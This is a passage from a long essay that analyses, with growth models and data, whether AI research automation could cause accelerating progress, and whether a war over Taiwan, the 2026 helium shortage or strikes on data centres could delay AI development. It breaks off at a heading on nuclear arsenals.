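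A short delay to this kind of breakthrough matters more now than it did in Shulman and Sandberg's argument. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, mostly because the company spent more, so two more years at that rate would allow 16 times as many copies. Hardware that doubled every two years would allow only twice as many. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last once the leading companies have absorbed most of the world's supply of computing power. To sustain it, the whole AI industry would have to more than double its yearly investment in chips and data centres every year, starting from perhaps a trillion dollars in 2027. That would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

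## Could AI reach human level and then fail to accelerate?

A company with millions of human-level AI workers could assign many of them to improve AI. Better AI would add to the research effort, but each discovery would leave fewer easy ones to make. If the growing difficulty outweighs the extra effort, AI could reach human level and then stagnate, which is one of the futures Broderick lists.

### The condition for acceleration

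Economists describe this contest with a formula that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software. If A is the efficiency of the software, R is the research effort and g is the yearly growth rate of A, then

g = c R^λ A^(−β),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers double the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, they raise it only 1.4-fold, because they duplicate one another's work or wait for the same results. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, the same team achieves half the growth rate once the software is twice as efficient.

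While people do the research, a company has to keep hiring to hold g constant. The extra effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty, so

λ × (growth rate of R) = β × (growth rate of A).

The ratio r = λ/β, which economists call the returns to research, is therefore the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If r is 2, efficiency doubles twice each time effort doubles. Under steady growth, the total effort so far doubles as often as current effort, so we can count either one.

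Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R makes g proportional to

A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β).

If r is above 1, λ is larger than β, so each improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each improvement lowers the growth rate.

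For example, suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If λ is 1.2, a tenfold gain in efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 10^0.2, or about 1.6. Each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before, and ten doublings take just under six years. If λ is 0.8, the same tenfold gain divides the growth rate by about 1.6. Each doubling then takes about 15 per cent longer than the one before, and ten doublings take about twenty years.

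The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is also 1.2, but a tenfold gain raises the growth rate by only about a quarter.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that even complete automation of AI research leads to an intelligence explosion only if the returns are high enough. This contradicts Good's 1965 claim that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" produce one.

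### Slowing down without stopping

When r is below 1 in Jones's formula, efficiency keeps growing without limit, though each doubling takes longer than the last. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, by contrast, each gain is half the one before, and the total improvement levels off at about 21 per cent.

Automation could also raise the growth rate at the start, because a company would suddenly have far more researchers. Suppose software efficiency normally triples every year, automation makes it grow eight times as fast, λ is 0.8 and β is 1. Growth then slows, returning to its old rate after about four years. By then, software is about 33,000 times as efficient, a gain that would have taken nine and a half years at the old pace. AI would have failed to accelerate in the formula's sense, but those four years might look like acceleration to the people living through them.

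Forethought simulated this process many times with values drawn from wide ranges. It assumed an initial speed-up of between 2 and 32 times, a 60 per cent chance that progress would then accelerate, and room for software to become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient. In about 60 per cent of the simulations, AI made at least three years' worth of progress within one year, and in about 20 per cent it made at least ten years' worth. Because the chance of acceleration was assumed, the simulations are no evidence that r is above 1, but they do suggest that a large burst of progress is possible under quite varied assumptions.

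### Estimating r from past research

To estimate r, researchers need to know how fast efficiency and effort grew in the same field. Erdil and colleagues estimated both for four kinds of software, measuring effort by the number of people who had published papers on each. The four included SAT solvers, which determine whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and reinforcement learning, where sample efficiency is how little experience a program needs to learn a task.

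| Field | Period | Central estimate of r | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Sample efficiency in reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. Even that result is less certain than it looks, because Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for efficiency growth in each field, an average over the whole period. For SAT solvers, they combined Moore's Law with a paper's remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware to estimate that efficiency doubled every two years.

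Erdil and colleagues had much better data for the chess program Stockfish, whose developers publish the number of tests they run each day. Its efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. But that shortcut assumes that both grew steadily for a long time. When the researchers fitted the whole formula to 255 measurements of the program's strength, r came out at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The choice of method moved the estimate from well above the threshold to slightly below it.

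For the US economy as a whole, the estimate was about 0.25. Here A is total factor productivity, the part of output that more workers and capital cannot explain. Productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together over 66 years that the data are only about as informative about λ and β separately as three independent observations would be. Erdil and colleagues could not statistically rule out that the number of researchers had no effect. They also warn that, in any field, causation may run the other way if research money goes where progress looks promising.

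The value of r is less clear, but according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, both Erdil and colleagues and a 2025 Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson found that software progress does not accelerate by itself. Earlier discoveries do not make later ones easy enough for progress to accelerate without a growing research effort, which AI would have to supply.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, find a substantial probability that r is above 1 in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. But they consider the data weak and the formula probably wrong in important ways. Its main omission is the growing computing power that researchers in these fields had for their experiments. If that computing power produced some of the progress, counting only the researchers overstates r, and automated researchers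 with a fixed number of chips would do worse than the historical figures suggest.

### Too many researchers for the available chips

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 10 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of its products, and most of the rest for experiments.

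A standard formula for combining two inputs shows how scarce computing power could limit research. If L is research labour, E is the computing power for experiments, and both matter equally at the start, then

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is close to zero, extra researchers without extra chips are useless. If it is 1 or more, enough researchers can make up for any shortage of chips. Between 0 and 1, extra labour always helps a little, but even an unlimited amount can multiply research output only by

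2^(σ/(1−σ)).

If σ is 0.5, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would at most double the field's output. If σ is five sixths (about 0.83), output could grow up to 32-fold, and if σ is 0.9, up to 512-fold. Moderately different estimates of σ therefore lead to very different conclusions about how much unlimited AI researchers would transform the field.

The bottleneck also makes it harder to start an acceleration. If labour and chips matter equally, 1 per cent more labour produces only about half a per cent more research. To accelerate on fixed hardware, r must then be above 2 instead of 1. The requirement rises as labour increases. With ten times as much labour, r must be above 2.6 if σ is 0.83, and above 11 if σ is 0.5. Most estimates of r from past research are below even the lowest of these figures.

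This calculation may be too pessimistic, because better software can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If a test that used to need a thousand chips needs only a hundred, the same machines can run ten times as many tests, so the effective computing power for experiments grows along with labour. However, if researchers can trust only experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and those runs always use all the available chips, better software does not help them run more experiments.

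In principle, economists can estimate σ from how laboratories respond to changes in relative prices. If chips became half as expensive relative to researchers, a laboratory would use about 1.4 times as many chips per researcher with a σ of 0.5, and four times as many with a σ of 2. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ this way in 2025, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they helped to write, calls their findings inconclusive. Laboratories may have bought more chips because larger models need larger experiments, which would be hard to distinguish from replacing people with chips.

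The same work proposes an experiment in which a company gives its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compares their progress, though it acknowledges that this would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Managers can be wrong, but they probably know more about what slows their own projects than an outsider can infer from prices.

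### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence. He doubts that its intelligence would then grow fast enough, for long enough, to leave people far behind. Chalmers considered the possibility of machines as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Thorstad thinks growth on this scale would be so unusual that anyone who predicts it needs strong evidence.

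Rapid growth in the past is not enough to show that growth will continue, because it often stops. Thorstad gives the example of a 1960 model in which the world's population grew faster and faster, becoming infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond. The fish near the surface are easy to catch, and after a while only the shrewd ones at the bottom remain. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. He argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it lies in the problem and not in the people working on it.

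This is a good argument for a β above zero, but it does not show that r is below 1. In Thorstad's own example, Moore's Law, the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up the pace by increasing its effort 18-fold. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while effort doubled only about four times, so r was about 5. Ideas became much harder to find, but progress would still have accelerated if better chips had increased the research effort in proportion.

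Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and other fields, exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but it would be odd to say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Accelerating growth in intelligence looks hopeless if it requires computing power to grow even faster.

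Whether growth looks linear or exponential depends on the unit. Leading models gain a fairly steady number of points a year on the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues devised, while the time horizons METR measures double every few months. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially, and METR's, first published the year after his article, is a candidate. The condition for acceleration, however, does not depend on the unit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* multiplies the effect of efficiency on capability by the effect of capability on research, and changing the unit alters these effects in opposite ways, so their product stays the same. More efficient software also allows more copies to run at once, so research effort could grow even if no single copy became cleverer.

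Thorstad is more convincing about bottlenecks and physical limits. A process can run no faster than its slowest necessary part, and building chip factories or power stations takes time, however clever the builders are. He also finds a gap in Chalmers's defence of the proportionality thesis, which holds that design ability keeps pace with intelligence. Chalmers pointed out that a fairly small difference in ability separated Alan Turing from an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

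His objections weaken confident forecasts that intelligence will grow a thousandfold or more. They give less reason to expect AI to stall at the human level, since he accepts that the first improvements after a breakthrough may come quickly. A singularity in Vinge's sense also requires only intelligence beyond the human level, which AI could reach even if progress were slowing.

### What AI contributes to AI research now

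If acceleration is coming, the first signs should appear inside the companies that develop AI. Most of the evidence comes from those companies, which have the best information but also a reason to present their products favourably.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote their code themselves until 2023, then began to copy short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit whole files. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites Anthropic's measurements, which show that the lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. It also cites Anthropic's comparison of decisions about AI research, in which the company's models from 2025 did better than human researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

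Neither measurement shows how much faster research went. Agents can easily write long programs, so eight times as much code may not contain eight times as many useful ideas. Choosing better experiments should save time, but the saving depends on how much the choice matters and how long each experiment takes.

Anthropic's figure for the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision, 26 per cent, is also self-reported. If that work had taken no time and the rest had taken as long as before, the work overall would have been only about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps people with the rest of their work.

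OpenAI's figures mostly describe how much AI its researchers use. In July 2026 the company said that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart that shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from close to nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the last jump came when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

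Researchers' heavy use of the agents suggests that they find them useful. In Jones's formula, though, spending on the agents is part of R, and its effect on A still has to be measured. If research effort rises steeply while software improves only at its usual rate, the returns to research are falling.

The outside evidence is more mixed. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, but people can misjudge this badly. In 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers less productive. In another study, reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones. But when Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra had AI attempt four research projects by itself, they found weaknesses in both its judgement and its execution.

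METR's test of AI research on NanoGPT, a small language model, comes closer to measuring returns. An agent looked for ways to train the model faster, and METR compared its cost with that of human contributors, who needed about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1 per cent of improvement. The agent found its first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. This fits a theory that agents quickly find the easy improvements and then gain little from searching longer. The result comes from a single run on one small model, and a more capable agent might make more progress.

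### How close is the threshold?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* combines these pieces in a rough calculation. It measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On past trends, software has to become roughly 15 per cent more efficient to raise a model's score by one point. The calculation assumes r is 1, because software efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. For progress to sustain itself, each additional point must therefore increase research effort by about 15 per cent, which is enough to produce the next point.

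Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was uncertain and possibly zero. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. If the whole fourfold gain came from those 16 points, each point added about 9 per cent, which is below the threshold of 15 per cent. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

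The 9 per cent estimate is probably too high. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the engineers' estimate as very likely exaggerated. Labour is also only one part of research. If it accounts for a third of research effort, as one estimate of the cost of developing models suggests, a fourfold gain in labour raises total research effort by only about 60 per cent, or about 3 per cent for each point.

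The threshold could also be lower. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year rather than threefold, as Epoch AI's best guess has it, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 per cent. The engineers' estimate, taken at face value, would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But computing power for coding agents has surged recently, so research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would reduce r and raise the threshold.

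Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who wrote the work with seven other economists, describe the calculation as very loose and a first draft in a note published by METR (2026). They list several reasons why an acceleration might fade, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The effect of each point on research also seems to be rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so a calculation based on the last two years may soon be out of date.

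### Short or narrow accelerations

AI could also pass the threshold for a time and then fall back below it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If it makes that process 100 times as efficient, training overall becomes less than twice as efficient. Progress looks explosive at first and then stalls, because nearly all the computing power goes to the process that AI cannot improve.

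Some improvements also have a natural limit. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, no rewriting can make it more than twice as fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses the term "growth spurt" for a period of faster progress that ends at such limits, and says growth spurts are likely. It predicts that AI will help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and least where checking takes many, as in designing a new kind of network. A spurt would end unless AI also learned to do research whose results take many resources to check.

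AI might also keep accelerating, but only in a narrow range of abilities. It needs only the skills of AI research to improve itself, so it could become superb at optimising algorithms and passing tests while hardly improving at medicine, management or anything else that is hard to score. This would be one of Chalmers's correlation obstacles. Today's AI already tends to be uneven in this way, doing best where a computer can check the answer.

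However, a narrow acceleration may broaden. While optimising for tests, AI might discover how to learn from few examples or how to keep learning after training. Either discovery would help with many other tasks and could remove a weakness that critics consider fundamental.

### When money buys more hardware

So far, we have assumed a fixed number of chips, which is the hardest case for acceleration. In practice, more capable AI earns more money and attracts more investment, and companies spend much of it on chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds this economic loop to the software loop. In the simplest version, progress accelerates if the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1. For example, a software loop with a strength of 0.6 fizzles out by itself, but adding an economic loop with a strength of 0.5 brings the total to 1.1, so progress accelerates.

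An intelligence explosion could therefore still happen even if software fails to accelerate on fixed hardware. However, it would need new chips every year, and building the factories, power supplies and data centres to provide and run them is much slower than copying a program. Local opposition has already stopped some of this construction, with at least 20 data-centre projects cancelled in the United States in the first three months of 2026. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. The economy may also grow too slowly to finance ever larger investments.

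## Could a conventional war stop AI development?

In *Hardware Trends and Software Futures*, his USENIX talk of April 2005, Vinge named semiconductor technology as "the single failure point" that could leave the world without computers. He doubted that faulty software could do this, as long as people used many different programs. Chips worried him more, because they are in almost everything and some types are so alike that one kind of attack could disable vast numbers of them. He thought people readily ignore a risk they cannot quantify when the behaviour that creates it brings growing rewards. One of his remedies was to encourage hobbyists who build things without semiconductors, because they might save civilisation even though they would not save many lives.

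Vinge was thinking of the chips people already own, but the places that make new ones matter at least as much for AI. A conventional war, fought without nuclear or biological weapons, could hardly destroy every chip, but it could cut off the few places that produce the most advanced ones.

### How an AI chip reaches a data centre

An AI chip starts as a design, often from an American company such as Nvidia. A factory called a fab then builds the circuits in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. The industry names each generation of manufacturing after a length in nanometres (nm), and smaller numbers mean denser circuits. According to the OECD's *The chip landscape*, AI chips come from the 3, 4 and 5 nm generations, which require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest patterns. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells these machines. Another plant then mounts the processor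 beside stacks of fast memory, a step called advanced packaging. The finished part goes into a server in a data centre with enough electricity and cooling to run it.

The scarcest part limits the output of the whole chain. If fabs produce a million processors but there is only enough memory for 300,000, the industry can finish 300,000 AI chips.

Taiwan leads in advanced processors and South Korea in memory. According to the OECD, Taiwan's fabs could start 1.55 million wafers a month in September 2025 for processors and other logic chips below 20 nm, compared with 0.84 million in the United States and 0.39 million in China. (The OECD converts all wafers to an eight-inch standard.) These figures include much older generations of chip than those used for AI, so they probably understate Taiwan's lead. For the main types of memory, South Korea had capacity for 4.58 million wafers a month, about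 twice that of China or Japan. Taiwanese companies also earned 58 per cent of the world's revenue from outsourced packaging and testing in 2022, according to US government figures reproduced in *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026).

Other fabs could not easily take over. The OECD counted only 48 that can make logic chips below 20 nm, and nearly all of them make nothing else. A plant that makes chips for car engines has the wrong machines. Plants with the right machines also have little spare capacity. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other companies' designs, was using its 3 and 5 nm lines fully in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). TSMC's share of revenue from contract chipmaking of every kind rose to 72.5 per cent that quarter, from 64.4 per cent in 2024 as reported in Focus Taiwan's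 *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026), while governments were paying to make the industry less dependent on one company.

### New factories outside Taiwan

Tung cites a Taiwanese research institute's forecast that Taiwan will have 61 per cent of the world's chipmaking capacity at 6 nm and below in 2029, compared with 16 per cent for the United States, 11 per cent for South Korea, 7 per cent for Japan and 1 per cent for China. Tung represents Taiwan in Singapore and has an interest in presenting it as indispensable.

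Other forecasters expect a larger American share. TSMC has raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion, to pay for six fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research centre. TrendForce's *TSMC Expands US Investment to US$165 Billion* (2025) projected that the United States would have 22 per cent of advanced contract capacity by 2030. The trade publication SemiMedia attributes a figure of about 28 per cent for that year to TrendForce. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Semiconductors Power the Modern World* also gives 28 per cent, but for 2032 and all logic chips below 10 nm. TrendForce summarises a forecast in which Taiwan's share of this broader class falls from 69 per cent in 2022 to 47 per cent in 2032. The forecasts use different definitions, but they all imply that a war over Taiwan in the early 2030s would still remove around half of the world's most advanced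 capacity.

The surviving factories would also make somewhat older chips. TSMC introduces each new generation in Taiwan, where it planned to begin mass production at 2 nm at the end of 2025. Tung expects the Arizona fabs to reach that generation only around 2030. Older chips use more electricity for the same work, but companies trained today's leading models on chips like these, so having older chips would matter less than having fewer of them.

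### Losing Taiwan's output without bombing a factory

A blockade of Taiwan could stop chip production there within weeks. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, generates more than 40 per cent of its electricity from natural gas, and normally stores no more than about two weeks' supply of gas. A power cut can ruin wafers that have been in production for months. Even if the blockading navy let fuel through, fabs would still need to import chemicals, gases and spare parts, and to export their finished chips.

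The fabs could also lose their staff in an invasion. Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps, and much of the knowledge of how to adjust them belongs to people who might flee, join the army or refuse to work for an occupier. Tung describes TSMC's plants abroad as heavily dependent on methods developed in Taiwan, where the company's main research centre is to have nearly 7,000 staff. Losing the staff in Taiwan would therefore also slow production and the development of new processes in Arizona.

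Defenders might sabotage the machines to keep them from the invader. They could do this without explosives, since dirt can make a fab useless. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan. If an invader captured a fab intact, equipment makers could still refuse to repair its machines. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) argue that even without a wider war, an invasion would stop most of the world's AI chip production because other countries would impose sanctions.

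Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's yearly output, and a blockade about half as much. A loss on that scale would reduce what companies could spend on AI. No country has ever had to replace the centre of the chip industry, so the best guide to how long recovery would take is ordinary fab construction. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and began mass production there about four and a half years later, in peacetime and with experienced staff from Taiwan. Governments could shorten delays from permits and labour disputes in an emergency, but they would all be ordering the same machines from ASML at once, and fewer people would know how to use them.

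The industry would probably recover eventually from a war confined to Taiwan, since ASML, the American and Japanese equipment makers, the chip designers and the Korean memory plants could all survive it. If the war spread to South Korea, new fabs in Arizona would lack memory for their processors. The United States plans to add 1.71 million wafers a month of memory capacity, according to the OECD, but not all of it is under construction.

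### The helium shortage of 2026

The 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel has already deprived chipmakers of helium, which they use to carry heat away during manufacturing. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reports that they have no affordable substitute. Neon might work but could cost 10,000 times as much.

According to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in February trapped a third of the world's helium supply in the Persian Gulf. In March, Iranian strikes hit Ras Laffan, the Qatari plant that produces it, and Qatar said restoring full operation would take at least three years. Taiwan seemed especially vulnerable. Its chipmakers bought nearly 88 per cent of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's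 semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*).

The price of helium tripled, and one supplier began rationing it to Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota. Yet TSMC shipped more chips in the second quarter than in the first, and its sales rose by 12 per cent. By July the United States had replaced Qatar as the main source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to customs data in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). The Korean memory maker SK Hynix said there was almost no chance the shortage would affect it. In November, the chemist Sophia Hayes told Marketplace that she had not heard of any chip plant shutting down.

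Chipmakers could outbid other buyers for helium. They use only about a fifth of the world's supply, so even with a third of it gone, the rest was more than three times what they needed. Other users had to cut back, including a University of Chicago laboratory that had to choose which machines to keep running after its supplier halved its allowance. Money would help less in a blockade of Taiwan, because buyers couldn't get a cargo through at any price. The shortage is therefore better evidence that the industry can replace a lost supplier than that it could survive losing access to its main factories.

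### New chips and installed chips

A war over Taiwan would mainly reduce the supply of new chips. Even if every fab in the world closed, AI companies could keep using the chips they already had, many of which are in the United States.

Suppose the world has 1 unit of AI computing power, and that in a normal year this would grow to 2.5. Factories would have to add 1.5 units that year. If war reduces the additions to 0.3 units a year, a fifth of the normal amount, the stock reaches 2.5 after

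(2.5 − 1) / 0.3 = 5 years.

It would otherwise have taken one year, so the delay is four years. If normal growth then resumed, every later milestone would also come four years late.

The delay depends heavily on how much production survives. If the world lost 61 per cent of its chip production, which is Taiwan's forecast share of advanced capacity, and other production continued as before, additions would be about 0.59 units a year. The stock would reach 2.5 after about two and a half years, a delay of only a year and a half. Additions might fall to 0.3 units a year if the war also disrupted packaging, memory or shipping, or if the surviving fabs could not quickly switch to AI chips.

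So far we have assumed that installed chips last for ever. If a tenth of them failed or went out of use each year, and factories added 0.3 units a year, the stock would take about fourteen years to reach 2.5. If 12 per cent were lost each year, the stock would never reach 2.5, because losses at that level would also be 0.3 units a year. Owners would have a strong reason to repair old chips and run them more gently, since they could not buy replacements.

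A long shortage is therefore much worse than a short one. At normal growth, the stock would reach 6.25 units after two years. At 0.3 units a year, reaching that level would take seventeen and a half years, even if nothing wore out. The length of the delay would depend mostly on how quickly other countries could build new fabs.

Companies would look for better software in the meantime, but if Gundlach and colleagues are right that most past gains from better algorithms appeared only in larger training runs, software would improve more slowly too. But the existing stock of chips might already be large enough to build human-level AI. A company that needed twice its present computing power to do so could rent or buy the rest from others. The more chips there are when a war begins, the more likely the war is to come too late to prevent human-level AI.

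### Attacks on data centres

An enemy could also attack chips already installed in data centres. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near an Amazon data centre in Bahrain and damaged it. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports that the attacks damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that water used to fight the fires did further damage. The sites had guards, fences and cameras to keep out intruders but no defence against missiles.

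The disruption to users was limited and local. AWS divides its data centres among 39 regions, each with at least three separate zones, so that if one zone fails, others can take over. But the zones in a region are all within 100 kilometres of each other, so the same military campaign can reach several. In April, disruption to a second zone took the whole Bahrain region offline. In July, Iran claimed a further attack there with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

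Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that in September AWS gave up on recovering data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, many using backups. AWS did not expect to give another update on Bahrain until early 2027.

The attacks may have done more to discourage new data centres than to reduce the world's computing power. The Emirates had planned a five-gigawatt complex, with OpenAI taking a fifth of the capacity. MSN's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), which carries a Wall Street Journal report, says that OpenAI had not signed a lease by mid-September and that the deal appeared stalled. The report does not establish that the strikes were the reason. If companies build in safer places instead, the main effect on AI will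 be some delay and extra cost.

A large training run is more vulnerable than an ordinary cloud service because it may need tens of thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, and there may be no spare site that large. But developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, and if they keep one somewhere else, they would lose the machines and some time in an attack, but not all their work. To stop AI development everywhere, an enemy would have to destroy many large sites in the United States and China, which could easily turn a conventional war into a nuclear one.

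### War as an accelerator of technology

War can also speed up technology, because governments spend more, accept more waste and set aside rules that normally slow projects down. The best-known example is the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs. The US Army took charge of it in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945, less than seven years after the discovery of nuclear fission. The project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. It developed in parallel several methods of producing the explosive material, because nobody knew which would work.

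The Second World War also helped computing, though less consistently. British engineers built the Colossus machines to help break German ciphers, and the US Army paid for ENIAC, a general-purpose electronic computer, to calculate firing tables for artillery. But ENIAC was not ready until after the war, and Britain kept Colossus secret for decades, so later designers learned little from it. Konrad Zuse completed the Z3, a programmable computer, in Berlin in 1941, but Allied bombing destroyed it two years later.

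A government at war could speed up AI in some of the same ways. It could override local opposition to data centres and power stations, and order surviving fabs to make AI chips instead of phone processors. It could also combine several companies' computers in one project. By Epoch AI's estimates, pooling the computers of the five developers with the most computing power might give a national project about three times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, without any new chips.

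Government money would speed up AI development less than it sped up atomic research in the 1940s, because atomic research had little funding beforehand, while AI companies already spend enormous sums on chips and data centres. Extra money cannot quickly replace lost chip factories, and weapons manufacturers compete for the same supplies. CBS News reports that the Pentagon has asked some contractors to quadruple their capacity to produce certain weapons, which need both chips and helium.

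The Manhattan Project also built its factories in the United States, far from the fighting. It depended on foreign uranium, but more than a thousand tons of rich ore from the Belgian Congo were already in a New York warehouse when the Army took over the project. Chips that are already installed could similarly supply a wartime AI project, but nobody knows whether there would be enough of them. Physicists could estimate how much uranium a bomb needed, but AI researchers have no comparable way to calculate how much computing power human-level AI will take.

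Fear of war has already increased state support for chipmaking. According to Tung, concern in Congress about trade disputes and military conflict helped bring about the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises American fabs. In January 2026, Taiwan agreed that its companies would invest up to $250 billion in the United States, and that its government would guarantee up to $250 billion in credit for further investment. If fabs funded because of this fear open before a war starts, they could speed up AI development in peacetime and shorten any delay caused by the war.

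## Could nuclear or biological war end technological civilisation?

A conventional war over Taiwan would leave other countries able to replace the lost chip factories. A nuclear war could destroy those countries too, and might cause famine in many that nobody attacked. Whether it permanently prevented a singularity would depend on how many people survived and whether their descendants could rebuild the industry needed to make computers.

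### Vinge's bad afternoon

In his 2007 talk, Vinge called two of his long-run futures "The Wheel of Time" and "A Return to MADness", the second after mutually assured destruction (MAD). In A Return to MADness, environmental stress that a singularity might have relieved drives nations back to nuclear confrontation, and one "bad afternoon" they use the weapons. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of the talk, the war returns humanity to the Stone Age and the survivors gradually die out.

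Vinge thought that people had forgotten how dangerous the years from 1970 to 1990 were. Tens of thousands of nuclear weapons might have gone off within days, perhaps without any political leader consciously choosing war. He was sceptical of two famous accounts of the aftermath, Jonathan Schell's book *The Fate of the Earth* and the first major study of nuclear winter, known as TTAPS after its authors' initials. But his scepticism did not reassure him much. Under mutually assured destruction, he argued, planners keep raising the level of damage they consider acceptable, and very clever people work to ensure that the weapons can exceed it. If nuclear war turned out to be less deadly than people believed, arsenals might therefore grow.

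Vinge (2013), in *MADness*, ranked war between great powers as the greatest threat, judged by likelihood times destructiveness. Mutually assured destruction (MAD) worried him more than the common fear that cheap weapons will let a few vandals destroy civilisation. Under MAD, hundreds of thousands of capable people, backed by the wealth of whole nations, prepare for a war that neither side can survive. MAD also relies on automated systems that act faster than anyone can think. He attributed humanity's survival of the twentieth century more to luck than to wisdom, and pointed out that the century is our only test case.

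In The Wheel of Time, Vinge's cycle of disasters and recoveries, the heroes are archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" who recover lost tools and techniques from the ruins. Vinge listed only a few works on how far civilisation might fall and how long recovery might take, including a novel of his own, and said he would like to see better ones.

### Arsenals and treaties in 2026

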